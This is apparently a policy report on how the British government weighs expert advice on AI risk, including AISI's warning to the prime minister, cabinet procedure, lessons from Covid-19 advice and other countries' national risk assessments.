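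In principle this is a sensible division. AISI measures what models can do, and the chief scientific adviser's office considers those measurements alongside evidence from economics, security and the social sciences. But ministers received two different messages in 2026. In June the office described five futures and declined to say which was likely. In November AISI's directors stated a tentative belief about where the current course was leading. A minister who had read both might reasonably ask whether the evidence had changed or whether the messages differed only because they came from different bodies. The chief scientific adviser is best placed to answer. Publishing a short opinion on the letter, saying which parts the adviser accepted and how confidently, would take little work.

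### One voice or several

Ministers tend to prefer a single adviser. A prime minister with an hour to spare can act on a two-sentence judgement, but the disagreement over loss of control in the International AI Safety Report leaves the reader about as unsure as before. A single adviser is also accountable, because if AISI's warning turns out badly wrong, everyone will know who gave it.

Advisers who speak with a single voice can be confidently wrong, and BSE is not the only example. In mid-March 2020 SAGE thought that UK cases of Covid-19 might be doubling every five or six days. A week later it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. The Covid-19 Inquiry found that advisers before the pandemic had lacked the freedom to dissent and had suffered from groupthink. It recommended using "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the official advice.

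A plural panel works better if it also reports where its members agree, which assumptions divide them, and what new evidence would help to decide between them. CSET did this for its workshop on AI that builds AI. Officials could have attached two pages of this kind to AISI's letter, and Burnham would still have had one clear judgement, along with the best argument against it.

MPs have heard a wider range of views than the letter gave. On 13 October 2026 Byrne's committee took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from four AI companies, and finally from AISI alongside senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). But Parliament's access to AISI has been uneven. In a letter published by UK Parliament, another inquiry's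 chair complained in September that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date AISI then offered fell in a recess.

### Whose evidence it is

AISI depends on companies for most of what it knows about unreleased models. It has no legal power to make them share anything, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading laboratories to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The Financial Times separately reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

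An institute in this position might soften its findings to stay on good terms with companies. The letter is mild evidence that AISI has not, since a company would not want a prime minister to read "no reliable evidence" about its safety methods. Its advice could also be biased in the opposite direction. Some company leaders have publicly called for slower development, and critics suspect them of wanting rules that would hold back their rivals. An adviser who relied on these leaders' evidence could unintentionally repeat their case.

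Dependence also affects how much a second warning is worth. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, and AISI's letter arrived on the Sunday. Suppose, with invented figures, that he began with a 10 per cent belief in the danger, and that each warning was three times as likely if the danger was real. If the two were independent, the odds would be

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\times 3\times 3=1$$

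which is a 50 per cent chance. If AISI's warning rested entirely on what the companies had told it, the second factor of three would disappear and the answer would be 25 per cent. The truth probably lies in between, because AISI's cyber tests are its own work, while evidence of AI speeding up research inside companies comes largely from the companies.

People also move between government and AI companies. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic.

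Advisers also need some protection from ministers. In 2009 the home secretary dismissed David Nutt, the chair of the government's drugs advisory committee, for publicly criticising government policy on cannabis and ecstasy. The government later published principles that protect the academic freedom of independent advisers. AISI's directors, by contrast, are officials, and the public could read their letter because the prime minister chose to release it. He might have been less willing to release a letter that said his policy was failing.

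*Guardrails for growth* lists the lack of legal powers over model access and of independent verification of safety claims. A law could give AISI the right to test models that companies want to sell in Britain. It would help less with models that an American company uses only internally, where self-improvement would probably start. To test those models, AISI would need inspectors on site or a company willing to let them in.

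## How cabinets settle disagreements over risk

Officials have usually agreed on the wording of a disputed forecast before it reaches British ministers, who then argue mainly about what to do and who should pay. A prime minister can reopen the argument about the forecast by asking for second opinions, as Boris Johnson did in September 2020.

### From officials to the prime minister

Officials settle most disagreements before they reach ministers. Departments comment on one another's drafts, and the Cabinet Office calls meetings about any remaining disputes. A department that thinks a forecast is exaggerated will often ask for softer wording, and the others may accept it to save time. Ministers then receive an agreed paper and may never learn that anybody objected.

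When a proposal affects several departments, the responsible minister normally seeks clearance by letter, a procedure civil servants call a write-round. The letter goes to the chair and members of the relevant cabinet committee, with a deadline. Colleagues can agree, object or attach conditions, and silence usually counts as consent. The chair then writes back with the decision. This is much faster than arranging a meeting of a dozen ministers, but a minister whose staff overlook a letter about AI safety may agree to the proposal without reading it.

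Committees meet when ministers fail to settle a matter by letter or when it is too important to settle that way. Their decisions bind the whole government, just as the full cabinet's do, and the prime minister decides which committees exist and who sits on them. Members rarely vote. The chair's summary of the discussion becomes the decision, so a chair with a firm view can usually prevail over a lukewarm majority. The minutes list the arguments but mostly leave out who made them. American intelligence agencies can dissent by name, but a British minister's doubts about a forecast are normally recorded without attribution in minutes that stay closed for 20 years.

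The National Security Council, which David Cameron set up in 2010, handles defence and intelligence matters. The prime minister chairs it, and the heads of the intelligence agencies attend. In a sudden emergency, ministers meet in COBR, a crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. A warning about loss of control could go to the National Security Council, COBR or an economic committee, and the choice would affect who discussed it. A warning can also bypass all of them, as AISI's letter to Burnham did.

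### Who approves the scores

In the 2010s ministers approved the national risk assessment collectively, normally through the National Security Council's sub-committee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report found that the government had removed this sub-committee from the committee structure by July 2019, half a year before the pandemic. The Cabinet Office has published much less about who approves changes to the current assessment, which officials can revise one risk at a time.

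The published method gives ministers no part in the scoring. A minister who thinks the score for AI-assisted hacking is too high can dispute the response, ask for more work or refuse to approve the assessment, but has no formal way to lower the score. Ministers could still influence it indirectly, because most risk owners are departments headed by a minister. That minister could ask for a milder worst-case scenario before any reviewer saw the draft, which would lower the score without anybody overruling an expert. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the drafts are secret.

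Ministers control the response much more openly. They choose the spending and the laws, and no rule requires them to follow the register's ranking or wait for a score.

### The same forecast, different costs

Departments can agree about a forecast and still want opposite policies, because each answers for different losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone accepts a 5 per cent chance that an unsafe AI model will cause £20 billion of damage. A rule requiring tests before release would prevent the damage but cost £500 million in lost growth. The last column shows how likely the damage must be before the rule is worth having:

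| Whose accounts | Cost of the rule | Damage prevented | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business department | £480 million | £4 billion | 12% |
| Interior ministry | £20 million | £16 billion | 0.125% |
| Government as a whole | £500 million | £20 billion | 2.5% |

If the probability is 5 per cent, the rule costs £500 million and saves the government £1 billion on average, but the business department would still be worse off. Its minister is unlikely to persuade the committee by saying that most of the damage would fall on others, and so has a reason to argue that 5 per cent is too high. The interior minister has no reason to check the figure, because the rule would benefit that ministry even at 1 per cent. A dispute that appears to be about evidence may therefore be about who pays. A chair could find out by asking each minister what probability would change their mind.

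The cost of a precaution appears in a finance ministry's budget this year, but the losses it prevents appear in no budget. In his witness statement to the Covid-19 Inquiry, Rishi Sunak described the chancellor's part in cabinet decisions as supplying economic and fiscal considerations. In August 2020, when Sunak was chancellor, the Treasury's Eat Out to Help Out scheme paid half the cost of restaurant meals on certain days, up to £10 a person. According to the BBC, the Inquiry found that the government had devised the scheme without scientific advice, and Sunak defended it by saying it protected jobs. It may well have done so, but ministers could not weigh the jobs against the infections because nobody had asked the scientists.

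A proposed rule can also restrict departments themselves. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government promised an amendment, but Prime Minister's Office staff described this as a commitment to review whether the bill should also cover government services, a decision that would fall to the ministers who run them.

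Burnham changed the balance of interests in his first week in office, in July 2026, by spreading responsibility for technology policy across government (Ball 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Experts were divided about the changes. Involving more departments probably makes AI rules slower to agree, but it could also make it harder for a single department to both promote the industry and control the advice about its dangers.

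### The advice of September 2020

The best-documented British case of a prime minister weighing rival expert views comes from the second wave of Covid-19. On 21 September 2020 SAGE, the government's emergency science group, warned that new infections could be doubling every seven days and that the reopening of schools had only just begun to affect the figures. *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) lists possible measures, including advice to work from home and a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down.

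SAGE's summary of the options estimated that 14 days of greatly reduced transmission in October could put the epidemic back 28 days. The arithmetic depends on how quickly infections fall. If they double every *d* days before a lockdown and halve every *h* days during it, a lockdown of *T* days avoids *T* days of growth and also undoes some earlier growth, so the total delay is

$$T\left(1+\frac{d}{h}\right)$$

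For 14 days of restrictions to delay the epidemic by 28 days, infections have to halve as fast as they had been doubling. If halving took twice as long as doubling, the delay would be 21 days, and if infections only levelled off, it would be 14. A delay is also worth more if a vaccine is ready by the end of it. The first results from a large vaccine trial came on 9 November, so in September the case for delay rested partly on the hope that a vaccine would work.

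In its paper on the evidence, SAGE described the evidence base for such measures as weak and the estimates as considerably uncertain, and found the harms to education, mental health and the economy even harder to estimate. Yet the summary expressed high confidence that a circuit breaker would have a moderate effect on deaths, so ministers could give very different impressions by accurately quoting one document or the other.

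### The other scientists

On the evening before SAGE met, Johnson held a video call on the question "Should government intervene now and if so, how?" Simon Case, the cabinet secretary, chaired it, as Johnson (2023) recalled in *Written Statement of Boris Johnson*. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, attended, as did John Edmunds and Angela McLean, who both took part in the government's modelling. Three others came from outside the official advice system: Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan of Oxford University, and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist.

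The briefing pack, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published as *Covid-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023), includes notes by Gupta and Tegnell. Gupta argued that extraordinary measures were justified only if Covid-19 proved deadlier than influenza. Even then, she saw an alternative to general restrictions in protecting vulnerable people while those at low risk built up immunity. She thought immunity was probably already helping to keep infections down, but conceded that nobody could measure how close the country was to herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for an epidemic to stop growing.

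Tegnell's answer to the question was yes. He called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing, and described its work on contact tracing, restaurants, large gatherings and care homes. He also thought that most such measures had comparatively little effect and that evidence about them was limited. Although this put him closer to SAGE's critics about how much to expect, he agreed with SAGE about whether to act, so a prime minister who counted him simply as a dissenter would have misread his note.

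Participants remember the meeting differently. *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told* reports that McLean told the Inquiry she did not recall Johnson "saying anything" in response to the advice. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, told MPs in 2021 that Johnson had decided to "hit and hope". Heneghan and Gupta then wrote to say that Cummings's recollection of the meeting was incorrect and asked to correct the record.

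Johnson did not order a circuit breaker. On 22 September he told people to work from home if they could and pubs to close at 10 pm. On 12 October he announced three tiers of local restrictions, and the minutes of SAGE's 21 September meeting became public that day. On 31 October he announced a lockdown for England, which began five days later.

Gupta's and SAGE's arguments implied different predictions for the following weeks, which ministers could have checked. If immunity was already holding the virus back, growth should have slowed fairly soon. The Office for National Statistics estimated that about 1 in 500 people in England were infected in the week to 24 September and about 1 in 100 four weeks later, which means infections doubled roughly every 12 or 13 days. That was slower than SAGE's worst figure, perhaps partly because of the restrictions, but infections were nowhere near levelling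 off.

### What the Inquiry found wrong

The Inquiry accepted that ministers may reject scientific advice after weighing competing factors, but insisted that they clearly understand their reasons and the consequences, according to its summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). It criticised Johnson for repeatedly changing his mind and for choosing measures that SAGE had warned were unlikely to work, such as the "rule of six" limit on gatherings. On this account, the compromise was the worst outcome because neither SAGE nor Gupta had recommended it. A circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened the November lockdown or made it unnecessary, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

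That last judgement is less certain than the criticism of Johnson's indecision. Welsh ministers did order a 17-day "firebreak" lockdown from 23 October. Infections fell but climbed again within weeks, and Wales was back in lockdown before Christmas. An earlier lockdown in England, when fewer people were infected, might have done better, but the Welsh experience suggests that other measures would have had to follow it. Johnson dismissed the Inquiry's report as "muddled", according to Newswav. That does not change the point about reasons, because a prime minister who rejected a circuit breaker for its effect on schools and jobs could have said so and stuck to it.

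Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, found that SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single consensus view and left out minority opinions (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Vallance and Whitty described the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson, but this helped only the people in the room. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended the consensus approach because he expected that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person. Hallett broadly agreed that the system had worked, but for future emergencies she wanted minutes to state the group's confidence, explain what drives the uncertainty, and give ministers a range of options.

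Edmunds told the Inquiry that modellers had been slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because they were unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. AI advisers could make the same mistake if they assume that no British government would ever restrict a leading company. They may then not work out what a restriction would achieve, which would leave ministers without a worked-out option when they want one.

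Ministers also confused scenarios with forecasts. In autumn 2020, modellers drafted worst-case scenarios to show what could happen without countermeasures. The government used them in public to help justify the November lockdown, and newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when events turned out differently. Any minister who quoted the Take-Off scenario to defend an AI law would expose the scenario's writers to the same attacks.

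Scientific advice reached Northern Ireland's power-sharing executive only through the health department, where the chief medical officer was a senior official. Hallett recommended making the post independent, so that other ministers would not suspect that the advice served one department's interests. The argument applies fairly directly to AISI, which belongs to the technology department. The disagreement in Belfast became public in November 2020, when the Democratic Unionist Party blocked the health minister's plan to extend restrictions by two weeks. It used a cross-community vote, which requires support from both unionists and nationalists. Ministers in London have no such veto, and a prime minister who is sure of the decision can impose it.

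### The AI committee of 2026

There are signs of disagreement about AI in Burnham's government, but it is harder to identify who disagrees. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A week earlier, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and said he wanted the government to find a middle ground between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). Westminster includes MPs, advisers and journalists, so his remark does not show that he disagreed with a colleague.

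A middle course is sensible if it works reasonably well whichever camp is right. Testing models before release may be such a policy, because it costs little if the danger is imaginary and could prevent a lot of harm if it is real. A policy that ministers choose because it lies halfway between two groups has no such advantage, as the 10 pm closing time showed. Narayan's phrase could describe either kind of policy, and the details of the rules will show which he meant.

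Public statements became gloomier over the next two months. Burnham gave his "tipping point" warning on 30 November. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that two days later Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks. Narayan may have changed his mind after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, or he may have thought all along that cyberattacks were a serious danger and self-improving AI a remote one. It is hard to tell, because under collective responsibility ministers would follow the government's line in either case.

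The new AI Cabinet Committee gives ministers a place to argue over AI risk. Burnham will chair it, and its purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement did not list the members or set out a detailed remit. It also did not mention the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, so it is unclear whether the committee will direct the taskforce, replace it or only receive its papers.

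Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, called for something similar in August 2023, when AI first appeared in the National Risk Register. Tech Monitor (2023) reported that he thought ministers did not know what to do about AI and wanted the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to set up a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk. A security sub-committee would probably have given most weight to the intelligence agencies and to ministers held accountable for attacks. Burnham's committee must also pursue AI's opportunities, so it will have to hear from departments that want growth. Its membership list, once published, will be the best clue to how Burnham expects the arguments to go.

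The Budget has already reduced one likely disagreement, over funding. It provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The Treasury had therefore agreed to large spending before the committee existed. Rules that slow down companies will be harder to agree on, because they would reduce growth by an amount that is difficult to measure.

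Having the prime minister in the chair should ensure that senior ministers attend and that departments carry out what they agree. But Burnham has already said publicly that AI is near a tipping point, so a member who doubts it will be arguing against the person who sums up, and officials may hesitate to bring him evidence that progress has slowed. He could ask one minister to present the sceptical case at each meeting, or invite outside doubters, as Johnson did. The committee ought to record which of the sceptics' claims it rejected and why, so that members can reconsider them when new test results arrive.

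### Disagreement in Washington

The American cabinet has no collective responsibility. The constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and cabinet secretaries advise. Disputes about security go through committees of officials, then of deputies, then of secretaries, much as in London. But senior officials testify before Congress, which controls their budgets and can ask for their views, so a disagreement is much more likely to become public.

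On 16 September 2020, the same week that Johnson was hearing from his rival scientists, Robert Redfield, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told senators that a vaccine would not be generally available until the middle of 2021. Hours later Donald Trump told reporters that Redfield had made a mistake. Redfield kept his job. Americans learned of the dispute on the day it happened, whereas the British public waited three weeks to read what SAGE had advised. This openness did not produce a better policy, and the United States also had a terrible winter, but voters at least knew that Trump's health officials did not share his optimism.

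The documented American positions on frontier AI in 2026 are harder to reconcile. In September, Trump posted that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needs. If so, the White House had little reason to ask companies that month to withhold models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. But the request may have been mainly about seeing valuable technology first, with safety a minor concern, and it came from the president's own office. It is therefore poor evidence of a split between Trump and his advisers, even though the American system would allow them to disagree publicly.

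A British minister who thought "tipping point" was an exaggeration would normally have to keep quiet or resign. Prime ministers occasionally relax this rule. In 2016 Theresa May let ministers with long-standing objections to a third runway at Heathrow state them publicly for a limited period, though they could not campaign against the runway or attack it in Parliament. Burnham could make a narrower exception for AI by letting ministers disagree in public about the forecast while requiring them to support the policy. Opposition parties would quote ministers' doubts back at him, which is probably why no prime minister has tried it.

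## How other countries assess AI risk

Other governments have also had to decide where AI belongs among their national risks. Their documents differ in whether they list AI as a separate risk, whether they give a probability, who approves them, and how they show that experts disagreed.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of threats to civilisation over the next 30 years. Officials commissioned the work from a research centre that RAND runs for the homeland security department. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), compared AI with asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Separately, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates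 the US intelligence agencies, releases an Annual Threat Assessment on their behalf, most recently in 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*).

In the Netherlands, the intelligence services AIVD and MIVD and the national security coordinator, NCTV, wrote a paper on AI alone, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence", 2024). Ireland's Department of the Taoiseach (prime minister) issued the 2024 edition of the country's list of strategic risks, *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024). Swiss officials score disasters using the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026).

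| Document | Is AI a separate risk? | Probability for AI | Who signs it off | How it shows disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2026 | Yes, as a chronic risk off the matrix | None | Cabinet Office; the role of ministers is unclear | Uncertainty lines, for scored risks only |
| US catastrophic risk assessment, 2024 | Yes, one of six hazards | None; "deeply uncertain" | RAND; not official policy | Sets out rival views and rates the evidence |
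| US threat assessment, 2026 | No, a theme across other threats | No figure reported | Director of national intelligence, for all the agencies | Presents one collective view |
| Dutch AI analysis, 2024 | Yes, in its own paper | No headline figure | Two intelligence services and the security coordinator | Three bodies write as one |
| Irish risk list, 2024 | Yes, with "other advanced technologies" | None | Officials, chaired by the prime minister's department | The public can comment on the draft |
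| Swiss risk analysis, 2025 | No new entry; treated as a trend | None | Federal Office for Civil Protection | Publishes one value; individual estimates stay internal |

The table excludes horizon scanning like Canada's and Singapore's, although Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the cabinet, co-hosted the one-day scenario event behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

None of these governments seems to have published a numerical probability of an AI catastrophe, though some quantify other things. Swiss officials assign a monetary value to a human life, and RAND's team estimated how often a supervolcano erupts.

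### AI among six catastrophes

Willis and colleagues summarised the likelihood of each hazard and the quality of the evidence for it:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen; incomplete record |
| Warming above 4°C | Under 1 per cent | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
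| Nuclear war this century | From negligible to over 80 per cent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

They gave two reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. First, there is so little evidence about new or poorly understood risks that they would have had low confidence in any estimate, including one from a structured survey of experts. Second, the six hazards come from such different processes that ranking them by probability would hide more than it showed.

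The first reason is sound, but the report to Congress applied it unevenly. It said that the true probability of nuclear war cannot be known, yet it still printed the range of published estimates, from almost nothing to more than four in five. It could have done the same for AI. Including the gap between sceptics and worried specialists in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, for instance, would at least have shown Congress that some serious people thought the danger was large.

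RAND describes how each disaster could come about, what harm it would do, what could be done and how good the evidence is, instead of giving a probability. It counts four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, which includes people's control over their surroundings. The last category matters for AI because people might lose control of events without many dying. RAND's lowest band for deaths is "millions or fewer" and its highest is billions, while the UK gives its top score to anything over 1,000 deaths.

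The team then plotted the hazards on a chart with the geographic extent of the harm on one axis and the quality of the evidence on the other. A hazard can be plotted without a probability. AI appears twice, once for a general intelligence that does not share human aims and once for the effect of AI on existing dangers. This separation is useful because a person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still worry about software in a nuclear command centre. Willis and colleagues thought a machine launching missiles by itself was the least likely way for AI to lead to nuclear war. They thought it much more likely that a faulty system would wrongly report an incoming attack and a leader would order retaliation.

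RAND also warned readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability, a confusion that American intelligence analysts have a rule to prevent. It calls uncertainty "aleatory" when research could reduce it and "epistemic" when nobody can know the answer. Statisticians normally use the words almost the other way round, so an official who borrowed the labels might tell a colleague the opposite of what RAND meant.

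### Waiting for evidence

Willis and colleagues found inadequate evidence that AI's effects on other dangers would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they covered. That finding is dated because their search of the academic literature covered 2013 to 2023, before most of the evidence now central to the debate appeared. In one major database, their search terms for catastrophic risk matched 625 articles across the six hazards, of which 251 were about climate change and only 88 about AI.

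They recommended that governments develop plans when adequate evidence supports an assessment. For AI this could mean waiting too long, since AISI told Burnham that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only after it had begun. They also recommended more research, as well as planning that allows for unresolvable uncertainty, and their list of possible measures includes pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. But under response and recovery, where they listed measures such as food stockpiles and evacuation for other hazards, they wrote that the category did not apply to AI because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

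This is the weakest part of the assessment. Planners can prepare to switch off a data centre or run a hospital on paper without knowing how an AI system got out of control. The British government has since put money into responding to incidents with AI agents, without a risk score or agreement on the cause.

RAND's team was better at showing disagreement about values, which a score cannot capture. Some people argue that preventing human extinction should take priority even if extinction is very unlikely, because it would also prevent all future lives. Critics answer that this sacrifices people alive now, and that talk of an AI catastrophe draws money and attention away from harms AI already does, such as invasions of privacy. Willis and colleagues took neither side and looked for measures that both groups could accept, such as helping communities cope better with any disaster.

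RAND could be candid about AI partly because nobody in government had to act on its findings, which is also a drawback. The assessment carries a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. In Britain, by contrast, the department that owns a risk has to defend its entry and plan for it.

### The American register

In March 2025 Donald Trump ordered the creation of a National Risk Register, which is closer to the British model. His order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025), also aims to shift more responsibility for preparedness to states, local governments and individuals, and gives cyberattacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather as examples of risks. According to the National League of Cities' *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness EO Fact Sheet* (2025), officials had until 14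 November 2025 to coordinate a register that "identifies, articulates and quantifies natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure and its users.

No public edition seems to have appeared. Officials may have missed the date, or they may have finished the register and kept it secret.

Either way, the order's wording would make AI risks hard to assess. It asks officials to quantify risks, which RAND's team had declined to do for AI only months earlier. It also refers to natural and malign risks, and a loss-of-control accident is neither. An official who read the order literally would include a power grid shutdown that a criminal caused with an AI agent, but not one that an agent caused while pursuing a task its owner had given it in good faith. The British category of "non-malicious" risks is clumsy, but it can include such accidents.

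### Analysts at arm's length

The Dutch risk assessment is less independent of government than RAND's work but more independent than Britain's, which relies on departments. A network of seven bodies, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, produced the national risk analysis, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). Its members include the public health institute, the applied research organisation TNO, the Clingendael institute for international relations and an economics consultancy. The network is not fully independent, because both intelligence services and a research centre linked to the justice ministry also belong to it, and the national security coordinator commissions the work. But a department that dislikes a finding cannot simply write a milder scenario, as a British risk owner could.

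Unlike RAND's assessment, the Dutch one has an official use. Ministers based the national security strategy for 2023 to 2029 on it, and the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirms that the assessment and the strategy remain the framework for the whole government. The network therefore influences policy but is not responsible for it.

The disadvantage is that the main assessment dates from 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. The network partly made up for this with its *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), which looks for changes since the original. The Dutch government told parliament that the network saw a transition in four areas of national security, and that most of the developments were negative. A light update like this takes little work and keeps a slow assessment usable, though AI can still change a lot in two years.

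The security services and the coordinator wrote the government's dedicated analysis of AI, without the network's research institutes as co-authors. The paper sorts the effects of AI by the national interest they threaten. Under territorial security it covers warfare and hackers' use of language models, and under economic security it covers dependence on large technology companies and on the countries that supply AI. This structure makes the paper easy for other departments to use, because each can find its own interest. It is less suited to dangers that start with the AI system itself, because it focuses on what someone might do with AI or who might withhold it.

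Intelligence services also know more about hostile states than about disputes among AI researchers. The network's mix of institutes would have been better suited to airing those disputes. Readers of a joint paper by three security bodies can't easily tell whether outside specialists would have agreed.

### Swiss workshops

Switzerland has no such paper, and its new national analysis, covering 2025, has no new entry on AI. Officials added three hazards (rockfall, heavy rain with surface runoff, and natural gas shortages) and removed three. AI has come up in separate work on long-term trends, such as the report described in PreventionWeb's *Trend analysis civil protection 2030*. The Swiss case is still useful because officials publish, in unusual detail, how they arrive at a number when people disagree.

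Swiss officials write three scenarios of rising intensity for each hazard: significant, major and extreme. They score only the major one. The extreme one would be catastrophic for the whole country, and officials define it as barely conceivable. This method is more open than the British one, because readers can see the worse scenario that officials did not score. With AI, though, the score would depend almost entirely on which scenario officials called "major", just as it depends in Britain on which scenario they choose as the reasonable worst case.

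Between six and 25 experts then attend a workshop, a face-to-face version of the Delphi method. Each writes down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. The moderators enter the figures in a spreadsheet that shows the median, mean, minimum and maximum. The people with the lowest and highest estimates explain their reasoning first, and everyone may revise their estimate. If the group still cannot agree, officials use an average, or in some cases the median.

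Swiss experts can express likelihood as once in a given number of years. On that scale, the hypothetical five-expert panel's median of 2 per cent over five years means about once in 250 years, and its arithmetic mean of 8.5 per cent means about once in 56. The published rules would allow either. The discussion is well designed, because the expert who estimated 30 per cent has to explain why early on. But officials keep the individual estimates internal, so ministers and the public see only the final value.

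Of the 265 experts who contributed, 68 per cent worked in the public sector, 26 per cent in the private sector and 6 per cent in academia. This mix is reasonable for floods and power cuts, which public bodies manage, but a workshop on self-improving AI with the same proportions would include few people from the companies and universities that study it.

Swiss officials also convert every kind of damage into money and add it up, whereas in Britain the worst consequences drive the total. A death counts as 7.4 million francs, and a day without an essential service counts as 500 francs per person. Suppose, with invented figures, that a failed AI system cuts two million people off from essential services for three days:

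$$2{,}000{,}000\times 3\times 500 = 3\ \text{billion francs}$$

That equals about 400 deaths, even if nobody dies. The method therefore gives proper weight to widespread disruption without deaths, which is a likely form of a moderate AI accident. It handles the extreme case badly. The top band for deaths is anything over 10,000, and if an expert picks that band instead of giving a figure, the calculation assumes 17,000. Switzerland has about nine million people, so the calculation would then undercount the deaths from extinction by a factor of roughly 500.

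*Risk matrix and hazard files*, from Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection, plots malicious events and accidents on separate matrices. Experts rate malicious events by "plausibility", an index built from four indicators. This avoids the British problem, where the same event can score differently depending on the time window. But officials could not compare an AI-assisted cyberattack with an AI malfunction on one matrix, and they would have to decide which kind of event they were assessing before they started.

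Swiss officials review their whole risk analysis every five years, so the next full edition should come around 2030, three years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. Governments can reach opposite conclusions even about ordinary technology. The Swiss removed data centre outages from their analysis because they considered them less critical than five years earlier. Five months after the Swiss published their method, Britain added data infrastructure disruption to its register.

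### Asking the public

Irish officials publish their draft list of risks and invite comments on it. The 2024 edition lists 24 strategic risks under five headings. "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is one of five technological risks, along with energy security and cybersecurity. In 2023 the Department of the Taoiseach used the vaguer label "disruptive technology".

A group of officials from departments and agencies, chaired by the prime minister's department, draws up the list, according to the Westmeath Independent's *AI could displace jobs and undermine social cohesion, report warns*. The public had about ten weeks to respond for the 2023 edition. It had less than four for the 2024 edition, according to the Department of the Taoiseach's *The National Risk Assessment 2024 Public Consultation* (2024). It is unclear whether anyone from the public asked for AI to be named,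 since officials could easily have made the change themselves after two years of news about chatbots.

Consultation is a good way to find missing risks and to describe harms in terms that matter to people. A workshop of emergency planners might overlook the worries in the newspaper's headline, jobs and social cohesion. Consultation is poorly suited to estimating how likely loss of control is, and Irish officials do not use it for that. They want the list to be a basis for public and political discussion.

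The department says its assessments drew early attention to Brexit, housing shortages and pandemics. That is a fair record of identifying risks, but the assessments give no dates or probabilities, so they are hard to prove wrong. In 2030, a reader could check whether AI had turned out to matter, but not whether the 2024 entry on AI had been right.

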